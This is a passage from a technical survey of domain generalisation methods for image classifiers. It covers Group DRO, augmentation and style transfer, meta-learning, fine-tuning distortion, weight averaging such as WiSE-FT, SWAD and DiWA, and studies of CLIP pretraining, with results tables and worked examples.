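In the next update of the network, hospital C counts 2.7 times as much as hospital A. With a smaller step size of 0.01, the weights would take 100 updates to reach this ratio if the losses stayed the same. The weights stop changing once the three losses are equal. The method adds less than 5% to the training time.

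Group DRO can work poorly when one domain is harder for reasons that training cannot fix. If a fifth of hospital C's labels are wrong, its loss may stay the highest whatever the network learns. Group DRO will then give C almost all the weight, and the network will train mostly on the least reliable data.

### Waterbirds and the need for regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so the background is spuriously correlated with the type of bird. Combining the two bird types with the two backgrounds gives four groups. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show waterbirds on land.

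The table gives test accuracy for a ResNet-50, on average and in the worst of the four groups.

| Training | Plain training, average | Group DRO, average | Plain training, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |

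With the usual settings, both methods classified every training image correctly. Every group's loss was then close to zero, including the largest, so Group DRO had little left to improve. The errors appeared only on new images, probably because the network had memorised the 56 rare examples.

The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual one and prevented the network from fitting all the training data. Plain training then fitted the common cases at the expense of the rare ones, and got only 35.7% of the worst group's training images right. Group DRO got 97.5% of them right, and most of this accuracy carried over to new images. Early stopping, which ends training before the network can memorise the data, had a similar effect.

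Sagawa and colleagues conclude that Group DRO performs much like plain training unless the regularisation is strong. Their results on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, fit this conclusion better than their results on Waterbirds. When predicting hair colour, both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group with the usual settings. With a strong regularisation penalty, plain training scored 37.8% and Group DRO scored 86.7%. On Waterbirds, Group DRO was already 17 points ahead without the strong penalty.

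They improved the method further by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.06 for a group of 1,000, so small groups receive more weight. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

A simpler remedy is to sample every group equally often. After a wider search for settings, this reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for Group DRO and 63.7% for plain training, so most of the gain there came from balancing the groups. But equal sampling is less dependable than Group DRO. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 64.8%, below both plain training at 66.4% and Group DRO at 77.7%. Sagawa and colleagues chose the settings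 for all these results by worst-group validation accuracy, which requires validation data with group labels.

### Why known groups do not cover a new domain

The Waterbirds test images come from the same four groups as the training images. Group DRO protects against a change in how common the groups are, because the loss on any mixture of them is a weighted average of their losses:

$$R_{\text{mixture}} = \sum_g q_g R_g \;\le\; \max_g R_g.$$

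If the losses at three hospitals are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the loss on any mixture of their patients is at most 0.6. A fourth hospital with a different scanner is not such a mixture, and its loss could be far higher.

What group DRO learns depends heavily on the choice of groups, as Colored MNIST shows. If the groups are the two training domains, colour matches the label for 90% of images in one and 80% in the other. A classifier that uses only colour can keep its loss at or below 0.50 in both, while the best one that uses only shape has a loss of 0.56. Group DRO therefore favours a classifier that uses colour. In every mixture of these domains, colour matches the label for between 80% and 90% of images. The test domain, where it matches for only 10%, is not such a mixture, so group DRO does not protect against it.

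If the groups are instead the four combinations of colour and class, the same colour classifier has a loss of 1.61 in the two groups where colour is misleading. The shape classifier has a loss of 0.56 in every group, so Group DRO selects it. The test domain is also a mixture of these four groups. But to define them, a developer must already know that colour is the problem and record the colour of every training image. The choice of groups helps to explain why Group DRO did well on Waterbirds but slightly worse than plain training in DomainBed, where the groups were whole domains and the test domain was new.

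### Removing a feature by altering the images

A developer who knows that colour is the problem can also change the colours through data augmentation. If 80% of the digits in Colored MNIST get a random colour, colour matches the label for $0.2\times 90\% + 0.8\times 50\% = 58\%$ of images in the first training domain. Shape still matches for 75%, so it becomes the better cue. Augmentation of this kind needs no domain labels and works with a single training domain.

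The same change can remove a useful feature. Randomising colours would make it impossible to tell ripe tomatoes from green ones, and turning digits upside down would make a 6 look like a 9. Augmentation therefore assumes some invariance, as the penalties do, but the developer builds that assumption into the data.

Mixup is a less specific form of augmentation. It blends two examples and their labels, using a random number $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

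$$\tilde x = \beta x + (1-\beta)x', \qquad \tilde y = \beta y + (1-\beta)y'.$$

Mixup between domains blends two images from different domains, along with their labels. With a weight of $\beta = 0.7$ on the first image, a photo of a dog and a sketch of a horse become one faint double image labelled 70% dog and 30% horse. Such blends give the network examples between the two styles and encourage its predictions to change gradually. Blending cannot supply a style that no training image has, and it does not remove a background that both images share. In DomainBed, mixup between domains scored almost the same as plain training.

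Blending features instead of pixels can help as part of a larger method. Heidari and Guo shift image features towards a text description of the test domain, then blend the shifted features with the originals. Without the blending, their average accuracy on PACS after training on photos fell from 60.3% to 56.5%.

### Style transfer on street scenes

Style transfer keeps the layout of one image and gives it the colours and textures of another. Eisenhardt and colleagues used it on the street-scene benchmark to make the game frames look like paintings. Their procedure turns the frame and the painting into features, then adjusts each feature channel of the frame to have the painting's mean and standard deviation:

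$$z' = \sigma_{\text{painting}}\,\frac{z - \mu_{\text{frame}}}{\sigma_{\text{frame}}} + \mu_{\text{painting}}.$$

A feature value two standard deviations above the frame's mean ends up two standard deviations above the painting's mean. A decoder then turns the features back into an image. Cars and pedestrians stay where they were, so each pixel's label still applies.

The table shows the average mIoU on the real streets as they added each part of their recipe, using a ResNet-18.

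| Training images | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Original game frames | 23.1% |
| Frames painted in styles from a pool of 10,000 paintings | 32.5% |
| The same, mixed with original frames | 33.0% |
| The same, with several painted versions of each frame | 33.8% |
| The same, with random changes of colour and brightness | 34.4% |

Most of the gain came from the large pool of styles. The complexity of the paintings' textures made almost no difference, with averages between 32.1% and 32.2% for simple, medium and complex textures. Paintings also worked better than styles taken from street photographs in the test collections, a source that domain generalisation would not normally allow. Street photographs probably vary much less than paintings, so this result may reflect the variety of the styles more than their source.

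Much simpler changes can achieve part of the gain. With the ResNet-50 and segmentation head, plain training reached 31.5%, random colour changes alone 37.9% and the full recipe 40.7%. With a vision transformer of similar size, colour changes added only 1.3 points and the full recipe 4.9. Eisenhardt and colleagues suggest that transformers rely less on texture to begin with.

The benefit also differs between classes. With a ResNet-101, the average score rose from 30.5% to 41.4% and the score for roads rose from 52.7% to 84.6%, but the score for trains fell from 5.0% to 4.4%. Eisenhardt and colleagues warn that style transfer can damage small objects and erase the texture that distinguishes classes.

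### Results from a single training domain

Heidari and colleagues train on a single domain and create five artificial domains, each by applying a fixed combination of three changes to the images. One combination rotates, shifts and slants the images. Another inverts their brightness, reduces the number of colour levels and evens out the contrast.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization*, make new training images with a text-to-image model, a network that produces pictures from descriptions. Their method has four steps:

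1. Learn a vector for each class from the training images. It takes the place of the class name in the description given to the image generator.
2. Start a list of styles with a few named ones, such as watercolour and oil painting.
3. Learn a vector for a new style. Training rewards images that differ from every style on the list but still show the right class. Add the new style to the list and repeat.
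4. Generate images of each class in these styles, and train the classifier on them together with the originals.

The next table compares methods after training on photographs alone. All the results are for a ResNet-18 but come from different studies. AdvST searches for alterations on which the current network performs poorly.

| Method | PACS, average on art, cartoons and sketches | DomainNet, average on five other styles |
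|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 31.0% | 24.0% |
| RandAugment (random standard alterations) | 44.6% | 26.3% |
| AdvST | 64.1% | 27.1% |
| Five artificial domains (Heidari and colleagues) | 65.3% | 28.3% |
| Text description of the test domain (Heidari and Guo) | 60.3% | 30.0% |
| Generated images (Xu and colleagues) | 62.1% | not reported |

Xu and colleagues report 34.0% for their own baseline on PACS, so the best methods add about 30 points. Mixup does not help here, as expected, because a blend of two photos contains no new style. The text description did not give a consistent advantage either. The method that uses it scores highest on DomainNet but trails AdvST and the five artificial domains on PACS.

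The test domain may not be entirely unseen when a method uses generated images, or real photographs as some street-scene methods do. The table below shows how PACS accuracy changed as Xu and colleagues added each part of their method.

| Training images | Trained on photos | Trained on sketches | Average over all four training domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 34.0% | 27.5% | 46.6% |
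| Plus generated photos of each class | 40.2% | 66.9% | 58.8% |
| Plus learned class vectors and named styles | 55.6% | 69.4% | 66.3% |
| Plus one learned style | 58.7% | 77.6% | 70.2% |
| Plus further learned styles | 62.1% | 80.3% | 72.7% |

When the original images were sketches, simply asking the generator for photos raised accuracy by 39 points. Photos were one of the three test domains in that case, so the generator supplied images in a style the classifier was not supposed to have seen. When the original images were photos, the same step added only six points. The generator had probably learned all four PACS styles from its own training data. Starting with different named styles changed the final average by at most 0.6 points, but those styles included line art and realism, which are also close to PACS domains.

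The gains extend beyond drawing styles. Xu and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on several domains at once, and their method reached 54.3% accuracy on Terra Incognita, compared with 46.1% for plain training.

In the same comparison, MixStyle, which mixes the feature statistics of different training images, averaged 60.3% over five datasets, compared with 63.9% for plain training. Its largest losses were on DomainNet, where it scored 34.0% against 43.8% for plain training, and Office-Home, where it scored 60.4% against 66.5%. The domains in both datasets differ mainly in style, which does not fit well with Xu and colleagues' suggestion that such methods struggle when the background or viewpoint changes instead of the style.

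### Rehearsing the final test

If developers have several training domains, they can use them to imitate the final test during training. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generalize*, call their version meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG). Meta-learning trains a model on many small learning problems so that it becomes better at learning or transferring. *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization* (2020) describes a common form of MLDG that picks one training domain at random in each iteration. With training domains A, B and C, one iteration might go as follows:

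1. Make C the pretend-test domain, and use A and B for pretend-training.
2. Compute the loss $F$ on A and B, and take a trial step from the current parameters $\Theta$ to $\Theta' = \Theta - \alpha\nabla F(\Theta)$.
3. Compute the loss $G$ on C with the trial parameters $\Theta'$.
4. Go back to $\Theta$ and take the real step, which lowers both losses together.

The objective is

$$\min_\Theta \; F(\Theta) + \beta\, G\big(\Theta - \alpha\nabla F(\Theta)\big).$$

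*From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), which applies the method to intensive-care data, explains that a trial step that helps the pretend-training domains but harms the pretend-test domain will affect the gradient of $G$, and therefore the real step.

A small example has two parameters, a weight $a$ on shape and a weight $b$ on colour. Shape is equally useful everywhere, but colour has the opposite meaning in the pretend-test domain:

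$$F = (a-1)^2 + (b-1)^2, \qquad G = (a-1)^2 + (b+1)^2.$$

Both weights start at 0, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$. The gradient of $F$ is $(-2, -2)$, so the trial step raises both weights to 0.2. This lowers $F$ from 2 to 1.28 but raises $G$ from 2 to 2.08. The gradient of $G$ at the trial point is $(-1.6, 2.4)$. To find the effect of changing the original weights, the algorithm multiplies this gradient by $1 - 0.1\times 2 = 0.8$, which gives $(-1.28, 1.92)$. The total gradient is $(-3.28, -0.08)$, and a real step of size 0.1 moves the weights to 0.328 for shape and 0.008 for colour.

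Adding up the ordinary losses on all three domains and taking the same size of step would give 0.4 and 0, which is very similar. Li and colleagues show where the two approaches differ by expanding the objective for small $\alpha$:

$$F(\Theta) + \beta\, G(\Theta) - \alpha\beta\,\nabla F(\Theta)\cdot\nabla G(\Theta).$$

The first two terms are a weighted form of plain training. The last term favours parameters at which the two gradients point in similar directions, so a step that lowers the loss on one set of domains also lowers it on the other.

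Rehearsal does not remove a spurious feature that is useful in all the training domains. In Colored MNIST, relying more on colour lowers the loss in both training domains, so the gradients agree and rehearsal does not discourage the use of colour. The method needs training domains that differ from each other in roughly the way the test domain will differ from them. Wang and colleagues write that meta-learning works well when there are very many domains. With three training domains, there are only three ways to choose one as the pretend-test domain.

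### What rehearsal gains and costs

On PACS, Li and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 70.0% for MLDG and 67.2% for plain training, both with AlexNet. The largest gain was on sketches, from 53.1% to 59.0%. With $\alpha$ set to 0, which removes the trial step, the average was 67.9%, so most of the improvement seemed to come from rehearsal. But Li and colleagues give no error margins, and $\alpha$ was only 0.0005 in the full method. The advantage has not held with stronger networks such as ResNet-50. MLDG was slightly below plain training in DomainBed, and Xu and colleagues list ResNet-50 averages over five datasets of 63.6% for MLDG and 63.9% for plain training.

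MLDG's results in reinforcement learning were better. Li and colleagues trained a policy to balance a pole on a cart for up to 200 time steps, using six pole lengths, and tested it on three others. Plain training on all six lengths together averaged 97 steps, with a standard deviation of 73 between runs, while MLDG averaged 165, with a standard deviation of 3. When both the pole's length and the cart's mass varied, plain training averaged 144 steps and MLDG 171. In a second task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, both methods failed in 5% of trials, but when they succeeded, MLDG needed about 126 steps and plain training 141. These small tasks and networks give limited evidence about larger systems.

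MLDG takes more computation than Group DRO because the real step depends on how the trial step would change, which requires second derivatives. An efficient implementation doesn't have to compute all of them, but by a rough count of operations, each iteration still takes at least twice as much computation as plain training on the same images. Some methods approximate the second derivatives. For example, Heidari and colleagues' method, which trains on original images and then adjusts part of the network on altered ones, compares gradients at two nearby sets of parameters.

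### What each approach assumes about the unseen domain

Suppose developers train a wildlife classifier on pictures from several cameras and use it at a new site where most pictures are grey infrared images taken at night. Group DRO can help if the training data include night images and the developers treat them as a separate group. The new site could then have any proportion of night images, as long as they resemble those in training.

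Rehearsal can help if some training cameras take mostly night images and others mostly daytime ones, because the network is then trained to transfer between the two. If every camera works only by day, rehearsal will cover changes in vegetation and camera angle, which may not help at all with infrared images.

Augmentation can help even without night images if the developers turn daytime pictures grey. They have to know in advance roughly how the new pictures will differ, or use an image generator that has learned the difference from other data. Removing colour also makes the classifier worse at telling apart species that differ mainly in colour.

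## Pretrained models, fine-tuning and weight averaging

The networks in most of the experiments so far began with pretraining on ImageNet. Many researchers now start from CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining) or a model like it, which learns from hundreds of millions of images and captions from the web. CLIP has an image encoder $g$ and a text encoder $h$, each of which produces a vector. Training makes the two vectors similar when a caption belongs to an image and dissimilar when it doesn't. The finished model can classify images without any training on the task, which researchers call zero-shot classification. They write a caption $s_j$ for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choose the class whose caption is most similar to the image:

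$$\hat y = \arg\max_j \,\langle g(x), h(s_j)\rangle.$$

### The starting network and the method

*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) tested DomainBed methods on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, using a transformer pretrained on about 400 million image-caption pairs. The table compares these results with earlier ones for the same methods on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, taken from *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) and *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022). All figures are average accuracies on unseen domains over PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet. SWAD and the moving average both average a network's weights over many training steps.

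| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Transformer, OpenCLIP | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 63.3% | 65.5% | 2.2 |
| CORAL | 64.5% | 65.0% | 0.5 |
| SWAD | 66.9% | 72.2% | 5.3 |
| Moving average | 66.5% | 73.6% | 7.1 |
| No fine-tuning (zero-shot) | not possible | 71.5% | |

With either averaging method, changing the starting network raised accuracy more than the method had on the ResNet-50. OpenCLIP without fine-tuning scored higher than any of the ResNet-50 methods. But plain training on the benchmark's labelled images lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by six points, which removed most of the benefit of the better starting network.

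The comparison is rough because the two networks differ in architecture as well as pretraining, and the studies chose their settings differently. The averages also hide a large exception on the camera-trap pictures of Terra Incognita, where OpenCLIP scored 33.2% without fine-tuning and 39.0% with plain training, compared with 46.1% for the ResNet-50.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, studied why fine-tuning can harm performance on unseen distributions. They compared full fine-tuning, which updates every layer, with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained features and trains only the last layer. They also tested linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. Their pretrained models included CLIP and MoCo-v2, which learns from images without labels.

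The next table gives average accuracy on held-out data from six training distributions and on ten test sets from other distributions, with separate results for two of the ten, DomainNet and CIFAR-10.1. For DomainNet, models were trained on sketches and tested on photos, clip art and paintings. CIFAR-10.1 is a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and was built with almost the same procedure as the original.

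| Training | In-distribution average | Out-of-distribution average | DomainNet | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 55.5% | 92.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% | 80.7% | 93.5% |

Full fine-tuning did better than linear probing on data from the training distribution, but seven points worse on average on data from other distributions. Among the test sets from other distributions, it did better only on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely imitate the training data.

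Kumar and colleagues explain the loss with a linear model, $f(x) = v^\top Bx$, where $B$ extracts the features and $v$ is the last layer. Each training step changes $B$ only in the directions that the training inputs span. In other directions, the features keep their old values, while the last layer adapts to the features that changed.

In a small example, a model has two inputs and one feature. The correct answer is $y = 2x_1 + 2x_2$. Pretraining has found the ideal feature, $h = x_1 + x_2$, so the best last layer multiplies $h$ by 2. In the task's training data, $x_2$ is always 0.

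1. Linear probing keeps the feature and learns $v = 2$. Its prediction is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, which is right everywhere.
2. Full fine-tuning starts with $v = 0$ and changes $v$ and the weight on $x_1$ together. With very small steps, it stops at $v = 1.25$ and a weight of 1.60 on $x_1$, because $1.25 \times 1.60 = 2$ fits the training data exactly. The weight on $x_2$ is still 1, so the prediction is $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$.
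3. If fine-tuning starts from the $v = 2$ that linear probing found, the training error is already zero and nothing changes.

For an input with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, full fine-tuning predicts 1.25 when the answer is 2, and no training example could have revealed the error. Kumar and colleagues prove that in the linear model this kind of error is present throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early does not avoid it. In their experiments, even choosing the stopping point and learning rate on the test data raised full fine-tuning only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing tuned the same way.

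They also measured how far the features moved in a ResNet-50 trained to recognise animals. The average distance was 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. Features of familiar images moved further, as the theory predicts, but the difference is small for a theory in which some features do not move at all. When they trained the last layer first, the distances fell to 0.0011 and 0.0009, which is clearer evidence for the remedy.

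The remedy has helped less on DomainBed. Teterwak and colleagues report that it reaches an average accuracy of 66.3% with OpenCLIP, less than one point above plain training, and Ramé and colleagues gained one point with a ResNet-50. One possible reason is that DomainBed models are trained on several domains at once, so fewer directions are missing from the training data. The quality of the pretrained features matters too. When Kumar and colleagues replaced MoCo-v2 with its weaker predecessor, they found that full fine-tuning can do better than linear probing on unfamiliar data, since poor features are less worth preserving.

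### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, let fine-tuning change the network and then partly reverse the change. Their method, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), has two steps:

1. Fine-tune the zero-shot model, with weights $\theta_0$, in the usual way to get weights $\theta_1$.
2. Average each weight with its original value, using a mixing coefficient $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

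$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

The result is a single network, so it takes no more computation to run than the original. The table shows the results of fine-tuning a large CLIP model on ImageNet. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of the same objects, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. The last column covers the table's three shifted test sets and two others.

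| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet Sketch | ImageNet-A | Average of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 89.0% | 60.9% | 77.7% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 89.4% | 64.7% | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The averaged network beat both the original CLIP and the fine-tuned model on all four individual test sets shown. It outperformed the fine-tuned model on two WILDS datasets, by 3.5 points on satellite images and 6.2 on camera-trap pictures, even though the original CLIP had less than 30% accuracy on both.

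WiSE-FT also makes model selection easier. With standard fine-tuning, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but their accuracies on the shifted test sets differed by as much as 8 points. A developer looking only at ImageNet results would have missed this difference. Weight averaging removed much of this sensitivity to the learning rate. It adds another setting, $\alpha$, but fixing $\alpha$ at 0.5 gave accuracy within half a point of the best average on the shifted sets.

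The explanation is simplest when only the last layer changes, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' scores. Suppose the original model scores a sketch of a lemon 8 for "lemon" and 4 for "tennis ball", while the fine-tuned model scores it 5 and 6. The averages are 6.5 and 5, so the combined model correctly chooses "lemon". The original model has more influence on the result because it is more confident, with a gap of 4 between its scores rather than 1. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original model was more confident on most of the shifted test sets and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet, so the average tended to follow whichever model was more accurate.

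When all layers change, there is no such simple equivalence, and averaging two networks trained from different random starting points usually gives a useless one. Averaging works here because both sets of weights lie in a region of low error, and the error stays low along the straight line between them. This depends on how the model is fine-tuned. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), which trains CLIP on partly masked images, reports that a medium $\alpha$ was no longer close to the best choice, and suggests that the weights may have left the low-error region.

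### Averaging along one run

SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely), by Cha and colleagues, doesn't need a zero-shot model. It averages the weights that a network passes through during a single training run:

1. Train as usual and monitor the loss on validation data from the training domains.
2. Start averaging at the point $t_s$ where the validation loss first stops improving. In their experiments, this means a value that the next two measurements do not beat.
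3. Stop at the point $t_e$ where the network starts to overfit. This means that the loss stays more than 20% or 30% above its value at $t_s$, depending on the dataset, for six measurements in a row.
4. Average the weights after every training step in between:

$$\theta_{\text{SWAD}} = \frac{1}{t_e - t_s + 1}\sum_{t=t_s}^{t_e}\theta_t.$$

SWAD averages the weights from every training step within an interval chosen by validation loss, whereas earlier methods averaged a few checkpoints, often fewer than ten. Both changes helped. SWAD's mean accuracy across PACS and VLCS was 83.0%, compared with 82.2% when it used only every hundredth step and 81.7% when the interval was fixed.

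### Averaging across runs

The networks along one run are all fairly similar. In DiWA (diverse weight averaging), Ramé and colleagues average networks from separate runs instead:

1. Take one pretrained network, add a last layer, and use the result as the common starting point.
2. Fine-tune it 20 times, varying the learning rate, other settings and the order of the data, but only within moderate ranges.
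3. Average the weights of all 20 networks. Alternatively, rank them by validation accuracy and add each one to the average only if it doesn't reduce the average network's validation accuracy.

DomainBed's hyperparameter search trains 20 networks and discards all but one, so averaging their weights takes little extra computation for anyone already running the search. Ramé and colleagues also averaged 60 networks from three searches, each with a different split between training and validation data.

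The next table gives accuracies on unseen domains, all with a ResNet-50. For the last three rows, Ramé and colleagues trained the last layer first, as Kumar and colleagues recommend.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, rerun by Cha and colleagues | 84.2% | 77.3% | 67.6% | 47.8% | 44.0% | 64.2% |
| SWAD | 88.1% | 79.1% | 70.6% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 66.9% |
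| Plain training, last layer first | 85.9% | 78.1% | 69.4% | 50.4% | 44.3% | 65.6% |
| Moving average, last layer first | 87.8% | 78.5% | 71.5% | 51.4% | 46.6% | 67.1% |
| DiWA, 60 networks, last layer first | 89.0% | 78.6% | 72.8% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 68.0% |

Cha and colleagues report a gain of 3.6 points for SWAD, measured against an older baseline of 63.3%. However, they trained three times as long on DomainNet, which alone raised the accuracy of plain training there from 40.9% to 44.0%. Compared with their own rerun of the baseline, SWAD gains 2.7 points. This is still a larger gain than any method achieved in the original DomainBed study, and SWAD improves accuracy on all five datasets.

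DiWA's advantage over averaging weights from a single training run is smaller, at 0.9 points with 60 networks and 0.5 points with 20. Averaging the predictions of 20 networks worked about as well as averaging their weights, but it requires running all 20 on every new image.

### Flat minima or different errors

Cha and colleagues attribute the gains to flat minima, which are regions where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. They suppose that moving to a new domain shifts the loss surface somewhat. If the training loss is $50\theta^2$ near one minimum and $2\theta^2$ near another, a shift of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 at the first and by 0.02 at the second. Plain training tends to stop near the edge of a flat region, and averaging moves the weights towards its centre. Their bound on the test loss has three parts:

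$$R_{d+1}(\theta) \;<\; \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma}\hat R(\theta+\Delta) \;+\; \frac{1}{2d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathrm{Div}(P_i,P_{d+1}) \;+\; c.$$

The first is the largest average training loss within a distance $\gamma$ of the weights, which is low in a flat region. The second measures the distance between the training and test domains. The value of $c$ depends mainly on the amount of data and the size of the network.

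Ramé and colleagues object that flatness does not affect the second term, so the test loss can be high even at a very flat minimum. They also point to SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation), an optimiser that seeks flat minima directly but averaged 64.5% in Cha and colleagues' experiments, well below SWAD. That comparison is not decisive, because SWAD's minima were also flatter than SAM's on PACS. A stronger objection is that SAM and SWAD together reached only 65.5%, less than SWAD alone. Cha and colleagues suggest that SAM makes the networks along the training run too similar, which is close to the alternative explanation.

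According to Ramé and colleagues, weight averaging works for the same reason as averaging predictions, which is that networks with different errors partly correct each other. For squared error and $M$ networks with similar weights, the expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance}\Big] + \text{a term that grows with the distance between the weights}.$$

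The bias is the error of the average prediction over many training runs, the variance measures how much predictions differ between runs, and the covariance measures how far two networks' predictions deviate from the average in the same direction. With 20 networks, a variance of 0.10 and a covariance of 0.08, the variance and covariance terms add up to 0.081. If the networks are more varied and the covariance falls to 0.02, the total is 0.024. This favours averaging networks from separate runs, but only while their weights remain close enough to average. When Ramé and colleagues used extreme settings, or a different random last layer for each run, the averaged network could perform worse than the individual networks.

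On Office-Home, the gain from averaging increased with the share of errors that the networks did not have in common. Training the networks with different objectives also helped. When the art images were held out, averaging 60 plainly trained networks gave 67.7% accuracy, and averaging a mixture of networks trained plainly, with mixup and with CORAL gave 69.1%.

The formula also explains why averaging does not help on Colored MNIST. Every network learns to use colour, and this shared mistake is part of the bias, which adding more networks does not reduce. Ramé and colleagues conclude that averaging protects against covariate shift, where the networks disagree about unfamiliar inputs, but not against concept shift. Cha and colleagues' bound does not cover Colored MNIST because it assumes that the correct label for an input is the same in every domain.

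Differences between the models' errors therefore explain more of the results than flatness does. But the link between covariate shift and variance depends on an approximation for very wide networks, and averaging could both lead to flatter regions and cancel errors.

### From averaging to CLIP-based methods

SWAD and DiWA were the leading DomainBed methods of 2021 and 2022. Later methods start from CLIP and try to preserve what it learned in pretraining. MIRO keeps the network's internal features close to those of the pretrained model. CLIPood averages the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones, as WiSE-FT does, and also uses CLIP's text encoder in the training loss. In Teterwak and colleagues' tests on OpenCLIP, MIRO averaged 75.0% and CLIPood 78.1%. Adding a moving average of the weights raised MIRO to 77.7%, so weight averaging is still useful within a larger method.

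*SHED* (2026) adapts CLIP's matching of images and text to unseen domains. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) argues that the usual benchmarks have too few classes and images to test models like CLIP properly, and adds a new one drawn from ImageNet. *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026) uses no labelled training domains. Because it adjusts the model to unlabelled images from the test domain, it is closer to domain adaptation.

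### Retraining CLIP without drawings

A model pretrained on the web has probably seen sketches, clip art and paintings already. To find out how much this matters, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed such images from the pretraining data and trained CLIP again:

1. They started with LAION-400M, a public set of web images and captions, and removed near-duplicates, which left about 200 million images.
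2. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural images, renditions such as drawings and paintings, or ambiguous cases.
3. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and set them to be right about 98% of the time when they assigned an image to one of the two main types. This produced 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.
4. They trained CLIP models from scratch on different selections and tested them on ImageNet and DomainNet test sets, after removing test images that belonged to the wrong type.

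The table compares three models, each trained on 57 million images.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

On most rendition test sets, the model trained without renditions was around 0.4 times as accurate as the model trained on the random sample. It did slightly better than the others on natural images, so it was not worse in general. The ratio hardly changed as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images. More natural images would therefore probably not have closed the gap, although the experiment cannot rule this out for datasets many times larger.

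An earlier attempt to remove the overlap deleted only images very similar to those in the test sets. At least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, so the model could still learn the style from other drawings. Several rendition test sets also contained natural images, which raised the natural-only model's score from 17.8% on the corrected versions to 22.0% on the uncorrected ones.

The study covers only one kind of shift, and its CLIP models are much less accurate than the best CLIP models. Still, it is strong evidence that much of CLIP's success on drawings comes from training on drawings.

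### What fine-tuning adds to pretraining

Teterwak and colleagues looked at the same problem from the other end, by asking which test images the pretrained model could already handle. For each image $I$ in DomainBed, they computed an alignment score, the cosine similarity between OpenCLIP's vectors for the image and for a caption $T$ naming its correct class:

$$\text{alignment}(I,T) = \frac{\langle g(I), h(T)\rangle}{\|g(I)\|\,\|h(T)\|}.$$

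They discarded images with scores below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and above 0.40, which often contained the class name as written text. They then split the rest at 0.21. The score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than a test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data did. A similar image in the pretraining data is apparently not enough if the model did not learn to connect it with the right word.

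| Model | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Plain training | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| SWAD | 78.6% | 51.1% |
| MIRO with moving average | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Trained on all domains, including the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

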